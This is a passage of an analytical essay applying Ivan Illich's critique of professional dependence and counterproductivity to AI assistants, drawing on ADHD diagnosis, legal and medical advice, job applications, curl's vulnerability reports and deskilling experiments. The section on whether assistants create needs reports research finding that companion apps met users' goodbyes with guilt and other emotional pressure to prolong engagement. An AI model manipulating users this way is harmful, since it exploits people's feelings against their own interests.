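Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is a useful test case because its boundaries have moved within living memory. For most of the twentieth century, doctors regarded it as a childhood disorder that patients would outgrow. *From hyperactive children to ADHD adults* (Conrad and Potter, 2000) uses its spread to adults as an example of how an established diagnosis expands.

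Cuomo, Pinzi and Fagiolini (2026), in *Childhood ADHD and Its Adult Mimics*, describe how DSM-5, the 2013 edition of the American psychiatric manual, changed the criteria for ADHD. Several symptoms now had to be present before the age of twelve instead of seven. People aged seventeen and over needed five symptoms of inattention or of hyperactivity instead of six. The manual also added adult examples, such as a feeling of restlessness in place of running and climbing. When researchers applied both sets of rules to the same sample of young adults, 2.8% qualified under the old rules and 3.55% under the new ones, so the committee's changes had enlarged the category by about a quarter.

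That effect is real, but it is too small and came too late to explain the whole rise. According to *Adult ADHD in Cultural Ecosocial Niches*, estimates of how many adults had ADHD rose from 1–2% in the early 1990s to 2–5% by 2010, before the new manual appeared. In a 2023 survey, about 6% of American adults said they had a current diagnosis, and about half of those had first received it as adults. Research pooled from several countries suggests that only 2.5–3% of adults have the condition. Overdiagnosis, a higher rate of ADHD in the United States or reporting errors could explain the gap. Doctors also missed many girls who were inattentive but quiet, and some of them are now getting a diagnosis in middle age. Cuomo and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes.

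The case fits Illich's three steps fairly well, since psychiatrists set the diagnostic criteria, doctors certify who meets them, and the main drugs need a prescription. But psychiatrists did not create all of the demand. *Diagnosing ADHD in adults in randomized controlled studies* notes that descriptions of symptoms on social media may lead people to recognize themselves and seek help.

Many adults who seek an ADHD diagnosis are glad they did. *Experienced consequences of being diagnosed with ADHD as an adult* (2015) reports interviews with adults who had received the diagnosis. All of them would have chosen the evaluation again, and all but two welcomed ADHD as an explanation for years of failure and of feeling different. Illich would have answered that a person who has learned to see herself as a patient is bound to be grateful for treatment. This reply is too easy, because it lets no patient's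 testimony count against him.

Comparisons with undiagnosed people are better evidence, and their results are less favourable to diagnosis. *Association of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Diagnosis With Adolescent Quality of Life* (2022) matched diagnosed children with undiagnosed children who had been equally hyperactive and inattentive. At 14 or 15, the diagnosed group reported a similar or worse quality of life and more self-harm. The differences were largest among those diagnosed at six or seven. Matching on behaviour can't rule out that the diagnosed children had other troubles, which might be why their parents sought help. *Overdiagnosis of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder in Children and Adolescents*, a 2021 review, found 14 studies in which a diagnosis gave people a sense of empowerment. Only two studies looked at mild cases, and both found harm. Illich's suspicion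 is therefore most useful for people near the threshold for a diagnosis, and does little for people with severe difficulties, such as a woman who has lost four jobs because she can't finish anything.

### Navarro's objection

Vicente Navarro, a health policy scholar at Johns Hopkins University, agreed that people had become dependent on medicine but denied that doctors were the cause. Navarro (1975) argued in *The Industrialization of Fetishism or the Fetishism of Industrialization* that capitalism creates this dependence and medical bureaucracies only administer it. In his account, most workers have no control over what they make or how they make it, so they look for satisfaction in what they can buy, including pills. The economy depends on sales, so it needs them to keep wanting more.

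In this view, doctors have less power than Illich supposed. Britain introduced national health insurance in 1911 even though the medical profession opposed it. In the United States, the Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations sponsored the scientific medicine that became the basis of doctors' authority. Navarro concluded that the profession loses whenever its interests conflict with those of the owners of industry.

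He thought self-care would change none of this. If people eat badly, advice to change their habits does not address why food companies sell what they do, or why, by his figures, 26 million Americans could not afford an adequate diet. Cleaver, in *Industrialism or Capitalism?*, makes a related criticism from a more sympathetic Marxist position. He finds that Illich describes harmful tools well but never explains who chose them. Cleaver argues that employers introduced machines to control workers, and that landlords exploited sharecroppers without modern machinery.

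One of Illich's two answers was that the same dependence appeared under every political system. Britain's National Health Service removed most fees, yet doctors there still judged the need for treatment to be as extensive as anywhere else. Soviet health costs rose by about 260% between 1960 and 1972. Navarro replied that the Soviet bureaucracy served the Communist Party, which had become a ruling class, and he could add that Britain was still capitalist. But if he can find a ruling class to blame in every country with dependent patients, it is hard to imagine a country that would count as evidence against him.

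Illich's other answer was that he did care about distribution. *The Right to Useful Unemployment* separates the gap between rich and poor from the helplessness that affects both, and ends by calling for equal access to food, fuel, living space and tools. It says little about how to overcome resistance to this, and it dismisses the class objection as a "frantic defence of privilege", which attacks his critics' motives.

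Navarro explains bad diets better than Illich does, because people can't cook food they can't afford. But the tonsil operations fit Illich's account better, since the children at the free clinic had equal access to surgery that most of them almost certainly didn't need. Anyone studying a helper should therefore ask both who profits from the need and whether the need would be real if the help were free.

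### Do assistants create needs?

AI companies suggest needs to users without any diagnostic manual. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that does research overnight based on a user's earlier chats and presents the results in the morning, before the user has asked for anything. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta was training some of its chatbots to message people first. The chatbots could do this within 14 days of a conversation if the user had sent at least five messages.

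Some products also discourage people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that there was more to tell. In experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly because people were curious or angry. These results may not hold for assistants used for practical tasks, such as fixing a spreadsheet, because companion apps sell company.

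Advertising can present an everyday act as a task for an AI assistant, but the public can evidently reject the need a company proposes. During the 2024 Olympics, a Google advertisement showed a father asking its Gemini model to help his daughter write a fan letter to her favourite athlete. Few parents had thought that a child needed software to write a fan letter. Many viewers objected that the girl should write it herself, and Google withdrew the advertisement from its Olympic coverage.

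These examples show companies trying to create demand, but not whether they succeeded. Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. People needed all three long before ChatGPT existed, but they may now feel that they need help in situations where they once didn't. A man who used to answer his sister's texts himself may now ask for a draft first, and counts of conversations can't show whether he used to manage alone. Some of the users Sharma and colleagues studied regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, which suggests that this change happens but doesn't show how often. A developer could find out how often by hiding suggestions from some users at random.

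### Who asks for advice

Health is the best-documented use. KFF, an American health research organization, found in 2024 that one in six adults, and one in four adults under thirty, asked chatbots about health at least once a month. In *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), the source of the figure of 40 million people a day, OpenAI also reported that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages concerned health care. In the United States, about seven in ten health conversations took place outside normal clinic hours.

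Personal advice makes up a smaller share of messages. Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.9% as being about relationships and personal reflection. But people were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so even 1.9% is roughly 50 million a day.

Data on legal advice are much poorer, and some of the clearest evidence comes from mistakes. The researcher Damien Charlotin collects court decisions on invented citations and other false material from AI. His list had passed 500 cases by November 2025, and many involved people representing themselves. The list shows that laypeople take AI's legal work into court, but it leaves out everyone whose citations were correct.

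Many of these people would otherwise have had no lawyer, so a tenant in that position who asks ChatGPT about an eviction notice isn't using it in place of a professional. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help or too little for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems.

### A helper without a licence

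The comparison with professions is weakest on certification. If an assistant tells a man that his restlessness sounds like ADHD, he can't use the transcript to get a prescription or extra time in an exam. He can also ignore the answer, put the same question to a rival model, or ask for the best reasons to doubt it. The professionals Illich described claimed knowledge that outsiders could not share, whereas an assistant will explain the diagnostic criteria and the drugs' side effects to anyone who asks.

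Legally, an AI assistant is often in the same position as the divorce kit. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in August 2025, though licensed therapists may still use it for some supporting tasks. OpenAI's rules forbid using its services for tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved. Such limits protect professionals' incomes and can also protect customers. DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of never testing whether its service was as good as a human lawyer's.

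In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which the AI service Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each renewal. The list excludes drugs for ADHD. A renewal is a modest decision, since a doctor has already made the diagnosis, but it is a certificate with legal force. If more states follow, AI assistants will have some of the power that now distinguishes doctors from them.

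Illich had good reasons to welcome an unlicensed helper. *Medical Nemesis* praises China's "barefoot doctors", lay health workers who treated their neighbours after brief training. Illich took their success as evidence that millions of ordinary people could learn to use almost every effective medical technique within months. He cautioned that rural China had had so little modern medicine that even a small amount made a large difference, and that university-trained doctors were already bringing the lay workers under their supervision.

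Something similar may be possible with AI. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians who had an AI model checking their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. There was no clear difference in how patients felt afterwards. The study tested trained staff, so it can't show what a patient could do alone.

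Bean and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs help laypeople assess medical problems in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the trial shows that access to professional knowledge does not by itself enable a layperson to use it.

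### Less dependence, or dependence on something else

Illich distrusted do-it-yourself versions of professional services. *The Right to Useful Unemployment* mocks some 2,700 American books that taught people how to be their own patients, and medicine cabinets designed to let people follow a doctor's orders by telephone. He thought these turned clients into junior professionals who applied the experts' categories to themselves. *Medical Nemesis* likewise argues that "doctors are not needed to medicalize a society's drugs."

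An assistant could have the same effect, because developers train it on a great deal of professional writing. Someone who asks why she keeps putting off her tax return may learn the term "executive dysfunction", complete a screening questionnaire and be advised to see a specialist. Cuomo and colleagues warn that such a questionnaire should start an evaluation, never replace it, so a careful assistant would be right to refer her, but the referral would also give the profession a new client. AI might therefore increase the demand for doctors even while it answers questions people used to ask them.

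Authority also does not depend entirely on a licence. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders and colleagues (2025) showed laypeople legal advice from lawyers and from ChatGPT. Participants were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice when they did not know the source, and about equally willing to act on either when they did. If people are as willing to act on an assistant's advice as on a lawyer's, the assistant can define their needs without having any power to certify them.

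The evidence that AI reduces dependence on professionals is suggestive at best. People who ask health questions at night may be avoiding a needless appointment, or they may be worrying and then seeing a doctor the next day. OpenAI, which published the figure on night-time questions, has an interest in the first reading. The evidence that dependence merely shifts from professionals to AI is no stronger. A patient who asks an assistant to explain a blood test may understand the next one herself or may paste in every later result, and the usage figures would count her first question the same way in both cases.

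People can benefit even when their dependence only shifts from professionals to an AI assistant. A tenant facing eviction is better off relying on a competent assistant than on nobody, although Illich would not have called her autonomous. But most assistants belong to companies, whereas a barefoot doctor lived in the village and carried the knowledge in his head, so Navarro's question about ownership is more pressing for AI than it was for medicine. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, though it promised to keep them away from conversations about health. A patient can ask a medical board to discipline a doctor who sells her a treatment she doesn't need. An assistant has no licence, so if it did the same, she would have to rely on the courts and consumer law.

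## Finding the point where more help defeats its purpose

Help can defeat its own purpose even when the need for it is real. People who buy cars to save time do need to travel, but if enough of them drive, they may all arrive later than before. Illich called this counterproductivity, and he thought medicine, schooling and transport had all reached it by the 1970s. AI assistants could likewise save each user time, yet leave everyone with less time than before anyone had one.

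### Losing the thing itself

*Medical Nemesis* distinguishes counterproductivity, in which more of something defeats its own purpose, from two effects that economists already recognized. One is declining marginal utility, which means that each extra unit brings less benefit than the last. A village's second daily bus helps people less than the first did, but it still helps. The other is negative externality, a harm that falls on people outside a transaction. Traffic leaves soot on washing beside the road, for example, but this doesn't defeat the purpose of driving. A traffic jam is counterproductive because drivers lose the time they bought their cars to save.

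A traffic jam is also an externality, since each driver delays the others, so Illich's categories overlap. His third category is still useful because it concerns a separate question, whether the users themselves end up with less of what they wanted. His explanation of the cause is narrower than his definition. He blames the destruction of conditions in which people can do things for themselves, as when traffic forces cyclists off the road. A jam that delayed only motorists would fit his definition, but his explanation would not cover it.

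### 1913 and 1955

In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich described institutions as passing two "watersheds". Medicine passed the first around 1913, when a patient with a standard disease became more likely than not to get effective treatment from a medical graduate. Doctors could measure their success at this stage, and many of the best remedies were simple, such as clean water, soap and quinine. Medicine passed the second around 1955, when it became evident that treatment was creating new kinds of disease, including infections with drug-resistant microbes. Illich thought that further growth in medicine after this point caused more suffering for more people.

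Illich says his argument doesn't strictly depend on the years he chose. But it does depend on there being some year when medicine's harms overtook its benefits, and he offers no way to find it. He says that society has no quantitative standards for adding up the loneliness, frustration and prolonged suffering that treatment produces. If so, nobody can show that these harms overtook the benefits in 1955 or any other year. Measured by the deaths it prevented, medicine kept becoming more useful long after 1955.

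Illich also argued that once an institution has passed its second watershed, people respond to the damage with more of what caused it. In *Energy and Equity* (1973), he observes that ambulances move clinics farther away than anyone can carry a sick child. The family then needs an ambulance, and a faster ambulance allows another clinic to close. *Medical Nemesis* generalizes this into a loop in which people need an institution's later products mainly to replace abilities that its earlier products took away.

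Roads provide some of the best evidence for such a loop. Duranton and Turner, in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), found that when American cities added motorway lanes, driving increased roughly in proportion, so the new lanes did little to relieve congestion. But the extra trips presumably benefited the people who made them, a gain that Illich's loop leaves out.

### The car that goes five miles an hour

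Illich's best-known calculation concerns a "model American" man who devotes more than 1,600 hours a year to his car and travels 7,500 miles in it. The hours include driving, idling and parking, as well as the work he does to pay for the car, petrol, insurance and fines. Dividing the miles by the hours gives 4.7 miles an hour, slightly faster than walking. The general formula is

effective speed = distance ÷ (hours spent travelling + hours worked to pay for it)

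Illich's result depends mainly on the hours worked to pay for the car, which equal its yearly cost divided by hourly pay. At an average of 25 miles an hour, driving 7,500 miles takes 300 of his 1,600 hours, which leaves 1,300 for everything else. Illich gives no breakdown, but 1,300 looks far too high. American workers earned about $4 an hour on average in 1973. If most of those hours were paid work, the man was spending roughly the price of a new car every year.

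If the car instead cost him $1,500 a year, he would work 375 hours to pay for it, and his effective speed would be 11 miles an hour, about that of a bicycle, which costs far less. If he earned $2 an hour, his effective speed would be 7 miles an hour, and if he earned $20, it would be 20. At $4 an hour, doubling the car's average speed to 50 would raise his effective speed only from 11 to 14. So a faster car is a poor bargain for a badly paid driver, as Illich suspected.

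The formula understates the car's benefit by assigning its whole cost to one man's travel, although the car may also carry three children and a week's shopping. But it overstates the benefit by counting every mile, including the extra miles a household has to drive once its local shop has closed. It would be better to divide the number of useful trips by the hours they take.

The calculation shows at most that a car was a bad purchase for one man. It doesn't show that cars had passed a threshold, because a man with an expensive car on an empty road would get the same result. Illich puts the threshold at 15 miles an hour and says that people everywhere had less time once speeds rose above it, but he gives no series of measurements to support this. Yacov Zahavi, who compared travel surveys from many cities in the 1970s, found that travellers in rich and poor cities spent broadly similar amounts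 of time travelling, a little over an hour a day. If that is right, people with faster vehicles mostly travelled farther in about the same time, though Zahavi's figures leave out the hours they worked to pay for their travel.

### Saving sixteen minutes and losing four

The same kind of accounting works for AI. Suppose an office worker needs 60 minutes to write a report unaided. With an assistant she needs 20 minutes, plus 15 to check the result. One report in ten contains a mistake that takes 90 minutes to repair, which adds an average of 9 minutes to each:

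20 + 15 + (0.1 × 90) = 44 minutes

She saves 16 minutes per report. But her colleagues use assistants too, and their reports have become longer and more frequent. If she now spends an extra 20 minutes reading for every report she writes, her total is 64 minutes, 4 more than before.

She can't get the time back by giving up the assistant herself, as the minutes per report show:

| | Colleagues work unaided | Colleagues use AI |
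|---|---|---|
| She works unaided | 60 | 80 |
| She uses AI | 44 | 64 |

A worker saves 16 minutes by using AI, whatever her colleagues do. But if everyone uses it for that reason, each spends 64 minutes instead of the 60 they would spend if nobody did. An experiment that gave AI assistants to a random half of the office would detect the 16-minute saving but not the overall loss, because both groups would have the same extra reading.

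Whether the office has a threshold depends on how the reading grows. If every new user adds the same amount, there is no threshold. Each one saves 16 minutes and costs the office 20, so it loses from the first user onward. A threshold appears if people can fit the first few long reports into quiet moments but later ones cause a backlog. Suppose the extra reading is 20 minutes multiplied by the square of *s*, the share of staff who use AI. Then

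average time per report = 60 − 16*s* + 20*s*²

The average is lowest, at about 57 minutes, when 40% of the staff use AI. Between 40% and 80%, each new user makes the office slower, though it is still faster than without AI. Above 80%, it is slower than without AI. "The point where more help does harm" could mean either 40% or 80%, and Illich doesn't separate the two. The difference matters because a manager should stop encouraging AI use at 40% but would gain from a complete ban only above 80%.

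The result also depends on the invented figures. If mistakes occurred in 28% of reports, the writer would save nothing even before the extra reading. If the longer reports contained something readers needed to know, part of the 20 minutes would be a benefit. In the software companies Chen and Stratton studied, longer reviews seem to have offset only part of the gain.

### Applications that anyone can write

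A written job application is useful to an employer partly because it takes effort. A good programmer can read a job description and write a specific reply more easily than a bad programmer can, so a specific reply is a sign of ability, or what economists call a signal. Once AI can write an equally specific reply for anyone, such a reply is no longer a sign of ability.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied job applications on Freelancer.com, where people hire freelancers for short jobs. Their data covered about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. They used a language model to score how closely each application in a large sample was tailored to the job. Before ChatGPT, an application that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances as much as bidding about $26 less. By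 spring 2024, that had fallen to about $15. Tailoring had also helped predict whether a worker would complete the job successfully, but it no longer did. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

The number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. The average time a worker spent reading the post and applying fell from 1.47 minutes to 1.08. Multiplying these averages gives a rough total for each job:

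before ChatGPT: 29 × 1.47 ≈ 43 minutes

after ChatGPT: 63 × 1.08 ≈ 68 minutes

Each application took less time, but the applicants for a job together spent about 60% more time applying. Employers were no more likely to hire anyone. AI may not explain the whole increase, since the number of workers applying also grew.

Galdin and Silbert isolated the effect of losing the signal by simulating the earlier market without written applications. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. But the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, because employers paid less for their less able workers and applicants no longer spent time writing. In the real market, the share of jobs that workers completed barely changed after ChatGPT's release.

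This is counterproductivity in a narrow sense, because a tool for writing better applications made applications less useful. It is weak support for Illich's larger theory, because the market worked almost as well as before despite losing much of a signal that employers had valued. The losers were good programmers, who found it harder to show that they were worth a higher price.

### Accurate reports that nobody has time to read

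A small team maintains curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on more than 30 billion devices, according to the security company AISLE (2026). In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the team was receiving three or four reports of security flaws a week. Seven people assessed them, which could take hours or days per report, and most turned out not to describe a security problem. AI had entirely made up some of the reports, including records of crashes that never happened. His slides for the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describe the exhaustion this caused and give 1 February 2026 as the date when curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

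Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the invented reports had practically disappeared since spring 2026. Better models are probably much of the reason, though ending the rewards may have helped. The team's workload still grew. Stenberg reported in *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026) that the team had recently received about ten new reports a day, roughly twenty times the rate of a year earlier. Most reports are now accurate, and an accurate report takes longer to deal with than an obvious invention. If each one takes one person four hours, ten a day are full-time work for five people.

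The reports have also made curl safer. AISLE says they led to 18 vulnerabilities being registered for a single release, the most ever. But many of the newer reports matter little. On 5 November 2026, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had asked to join sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The service rated 44 of them low in severity, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

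In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg complains that AI models keep finding odd combinations of settings that no real program is likely to use. Handling these protects nobody, but the curl team can't ignore a real flaw, because the vulnerability registration system allows appeals and somebody else would then register it. Each time the team announces fixes, researchers set their models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. This resembles Illich's loop, except that some of the searches find gaps that users need closed.

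So far most of the burden falls on the maintainers, and users still gain, so in Illich's terms this is mainly an externality. It would become counterproductive if trivial reports delayed the repair of a serious flaw, or if the maintainers gave up and nobody repaired anything. Stenberg says all the key maintainers feel overloaded, so there is a real risk that they will give up.

### More ideas than anyone can test

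Scientists report a similar shift from producing to checking. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* adds that 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments. It also notes that the survey drew its sample from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

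Checking AI's output uses up some of the time it saves. Among scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time on checking. Someone who saved seven hours and spent half of them checking would still gain three and a half, provided she had estimated the saving correctly. The programmers in METR's first trial had not estimated theirs correctly.

A longer backlog is better evidence of falling marginal benefit than of harm. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year is better off choosing from fifty than from twelve, provided it can tell which ones are promising. If thinking of ideas takes a fifth of a project's time and testing takes the rest, generating ideas instantly can make the project at most 25% faster, and after that more ideas hardly help. They would do harm only if scientists began to choose worse ones. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu told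 Gamble (2026) that the study hadn't examined the quality of the waiting hypotheses. About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which might mean worse choices, but most also reported broader and more ambitious research agendas.

In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji report that 98% of the academic ChatGPT users who answered their survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Their optimism doesn't prove that it will, because people notice their own saved hours long before they could notice a slowdown in a whole field.

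Peer review, in which scientists judge each other's papers before publication, is closer to the office example because the same people write and read the papers. The evidence so far is mostly concern. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls for new approaches to sustain peer review, and Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports concern about low-quality papers.

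If AI helps researchers submit more papers, the main danger is probably that overworked reviewers will let bad papers through, not that reviewing will use up the time AI saves. As a rough estimate, suppose AI lets a researcher submit four papers a year instead of three, and each paper needs three reviews of five hours. Her fair share of the extra reviewing is 15 hours a year, about as much time as AI saves her in two weeks. Reviewing would have to increase enormously to cancel the rest of the savings. Letting more bad papers through would harm science, but that harm would not show up in a count of hours.

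### When a technical remedy works

Illich's claim that technical remedies feed the harm is too strong. Mathematicians also faced a bottleneck in checking, because a long proof can take experts months to read. According to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), formal languages such as Lean, which let a computer verify every step, have removed this bottleneck by making checking much easier. People still have to decide whether a theorem is worth proving, but they no longer have to search the proof for errors.

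Lean works as a remedy because its checks are reliable and can keep up with the supply of proofs. Biologists have no comparable check. To find out whether a model has correctly predicted what a protein does, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system. AI might still shorten some of the work, such as finding suitable patients for a clinical trial, but the trial will take as long as the disease takes to respond to treatment.

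A technical remedy could easily make hiring worse. If employers use AI to rank applications, applicants can use AI to write for the ranking, then send more applications because each has less chance of success. A short paid trial task would test ability better, at least until AI can do the whole task, and by then the employer may not need to hire anyone.

### What would count against Illich

Illich was inconsistent about whether a threshold is a fact or a choice. In "Energy and Equity" he says that analysis can identify the range in which a technology begins to crowd out people's own efforts, and that each community must then decide how much of this it will tolerate. This sensibly separates evidence from politics. But in *Medical Nemesis* he writes that "only political judgment can assess the balance" of gains and losses. A critic who takes this literally can always say that unmeasured frustration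 outweighs any measured benefit, and no evidence could prove the critic wrong.

Some of the costs that Illich thought impossible to quantify can be partly measured. Researchers routinely ask people about pain and loneliness and can compare the answers over time. Converting loneliness into minutes or deaths is much harder, but a study can report the results separately and let readers weigh them.

Testing the theory requires naming the purpose, the people and the measure in advance. For AI at work, the theory could predict that as more staff use assistants, a company completes more good work at first and then less. A large employer could test this by randomly assigning whole offices to different levels of use, such as none, 40% and 100%, and counting everyone's time, including that of customers and non-users. If completed work kept increasing up to full use, Illich would be wrong about that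 kind of work. If it fell but better software restored it, he would be wrong about the loop. If offices that cut back did no better than the others, something other than the assistants probably caused the decline.

Even a clear result might not stay true for long. The threshold depends on how long AI-written reports are, how often they are wrong and how quickly people can check them, all of which can change with a new model. Curl's main problem changed from false reports to accurate ones in less than a year. Watching for congestion is probably more practical than predicting it. One warning sign is a fall in the share of material that anyone reads. On Freelancer.com, the share of applications that employers seem to have considered fell by about 14 percentage points after ChatGPT's release.

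### Turning back

Illich believed that a society could reverse an institution that had passed its second watershed. His example was China's barefoot doctors, though he wondered whether the change would last. China dismantled most of the system in the 1980s, after breaking up the collective farms that had paid for it.

Smaller cutbacks have lasted longer, such as the move away from routine tonsil operations. Stockholm began charging drivers to cross into the city centre in 2006, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Illich would have objected to the charge, because he thought higher fuel prices reduced pollution only by making travel more of a privilege.

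A quota avoids that objection because it treats everyone alike. In October 2026 curl limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time, whether or not they used AI. It also began requiring people to report less serious flaws in public, so that more volunteers could help assess them. This gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws, which Stenberg regards as unfortunate but unavoidable. A year earlier, the main preprint server for computer science stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, after AI made such papers very easy to produce.

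Curl and the preprint server could do this because each controls what it accepts. Nobody controls how many applications a job-seeker sends in total, and one employer who sets a limit does little to reduce that number. An office manager, by contrast, can set a rule for everyone without banning AI. If a limit on the length of reports cut the extra reading from 20 minutes to 10, all staff could keep using assistants and spend 54 minutes per report, six fewer than before they had AI.

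## Measuring what people can do when AI is taken away

An office worker who needs 60 minutes to write a report unaided might need 80 after two years of using an AI assistant. A manager who only timed her reports wouldn't notice, because everyone in the office now writes with AI. To detect the change, someone would have to take the assistant away and test her without it.

### The basic test

Researchers give some people an AI assistant, take it away, and compare what they can then do alone with what similar people can do who never had it:

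effect on unaided ability = unaided result after AI − unaided result of people who never had AI

Suppose a pupil solves 5 out of 10 problems at the start of term, 9 with an assistant, and 6 without it at the end of term. Her classmates, who practise alone, go from 5 to 7. Her drop from 9 to 6 shows only that the assistant was helping, though it is easy to mistake for a lost ability. She solves more problems than she did at the start, but using the assistant left her one problem behind her classmates. "Deskilling" covers both missed learning like hers and the loss of an ability, but showing a loss requires a measurement from before AI arrived.

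Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be weaker, busier or less interested than people who don't. It works only if nearly everyone assigned stays in the study. In hospitals and offices, researchers often can't assign anyone, so they compare results before and after AI arrives. Anything else that changed in those months also affects the comparison.

Using an assistant for ten minutes can deprive someone of practice or make them less patient, but it won't make them forget arithmetic. Over two years, people can lose a skill, but beginners can also improve without AI, so a long study needs a comparison group followed over the same period. Studies of veteran doctors are weak evidence about trainees, because veterans risk losing an ability that trainees have yet to acquire.

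If people know that the assistant will be taken away, they may study its answers harder than they normally would. Removing it without warning avoids this, but annoyance may make them do worse for a few minutes, even if they would have done fine the next morning.

### Fractions with and without GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind on American adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve. The researchers had given the model the solutions in advance, so people could get a correct answer just by asking. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and they knew that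 wrong answers would not reduce their pay.

The table gives the results for the three final problems in each experiment, with wrong answers as the remainder.

| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | After AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | Never had AI | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| 2. Fractions | After AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | Never had AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| 3. Reading | After AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
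| | Never had AI | 89% | 1% | 10% |

A flaw in how the first experiment excluded people could explain almost the whole gap between the groups. To remove people who couldn't do fractions at all, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. But people with GPT-5 could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. If those 43 would have solved one in ten of the final problems, including them would lower their group's result from 74% to about 57%, the same as the AI group's.

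Liu and colleagues point out this problem and fixed it in their second experiment. Its 667 participants first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded those who solved none of them. This time they lost similar shares of both groups, about 12% and 13%. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked solutions to the easy problems, and removed it when they removed GPT-5 from the other group. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. That gap is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, easily could be.

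The better of the two fraction experiments supports a modest fall in performance but does not by itself establish that people give up sooner. The third experiment provides stronger evidence that they do. It gave 201 participants reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. People who had used GPT-5 for five questions skipped 8% of the final three, compared with 1% in the other group. The researchers also counted answers given within five seconds as skipped, since nobody could have read the text in that time.

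In all three experiments, about half of the gap in solved problems came from extra skipping and half from extra wrong answers. Participants faced no penalty for skipping, and they might have tried harder in an exam. But both groups had the same pay and the same rules, so access to GPT-5 did change how they behaved.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons. People who get answers in seconds may come to feel that ordinary effort takes too long, and people who never struggle don't find out what they can do alone. Lack of practice is a simpler explanation, at least for the wrong answers. Those without AI had just worked through eleven or twelve fraction problems themselves, and many of those with AI had not. A third group with a printed answer key instead of GPT-5 would help to separate these explanations. If that group did just as badly, the cause would be easy access to answers rather than AI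 in particular.

What people asked the AI for seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with GPT-5 said they had mainly used it to get answers. This group later solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. Those who asked for answers also skipped more problems, 13% against 5%.

However, people chose for themselves whether to ask for hints. The remaining 12% had GPT-5 but said they did not use it, and they solved 89%, far more than the 77% in the group that never had it. GPT-5 can hardly have improved their fraction skills if they did not use it, so they must have been more able or more determined from the start, even though the three easy problems had shown no significant difference between the groups. The people who asked for hints may also have differed from the others in ability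 or determination.

### When AI does the exercise

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students, aged roughly 14 to 17, at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without laptops or books. The researchers assigned classes to practise with only their books, with a plain version of GPT-4, or with a version that had the correct solutions and gave hints without revealing the answer.

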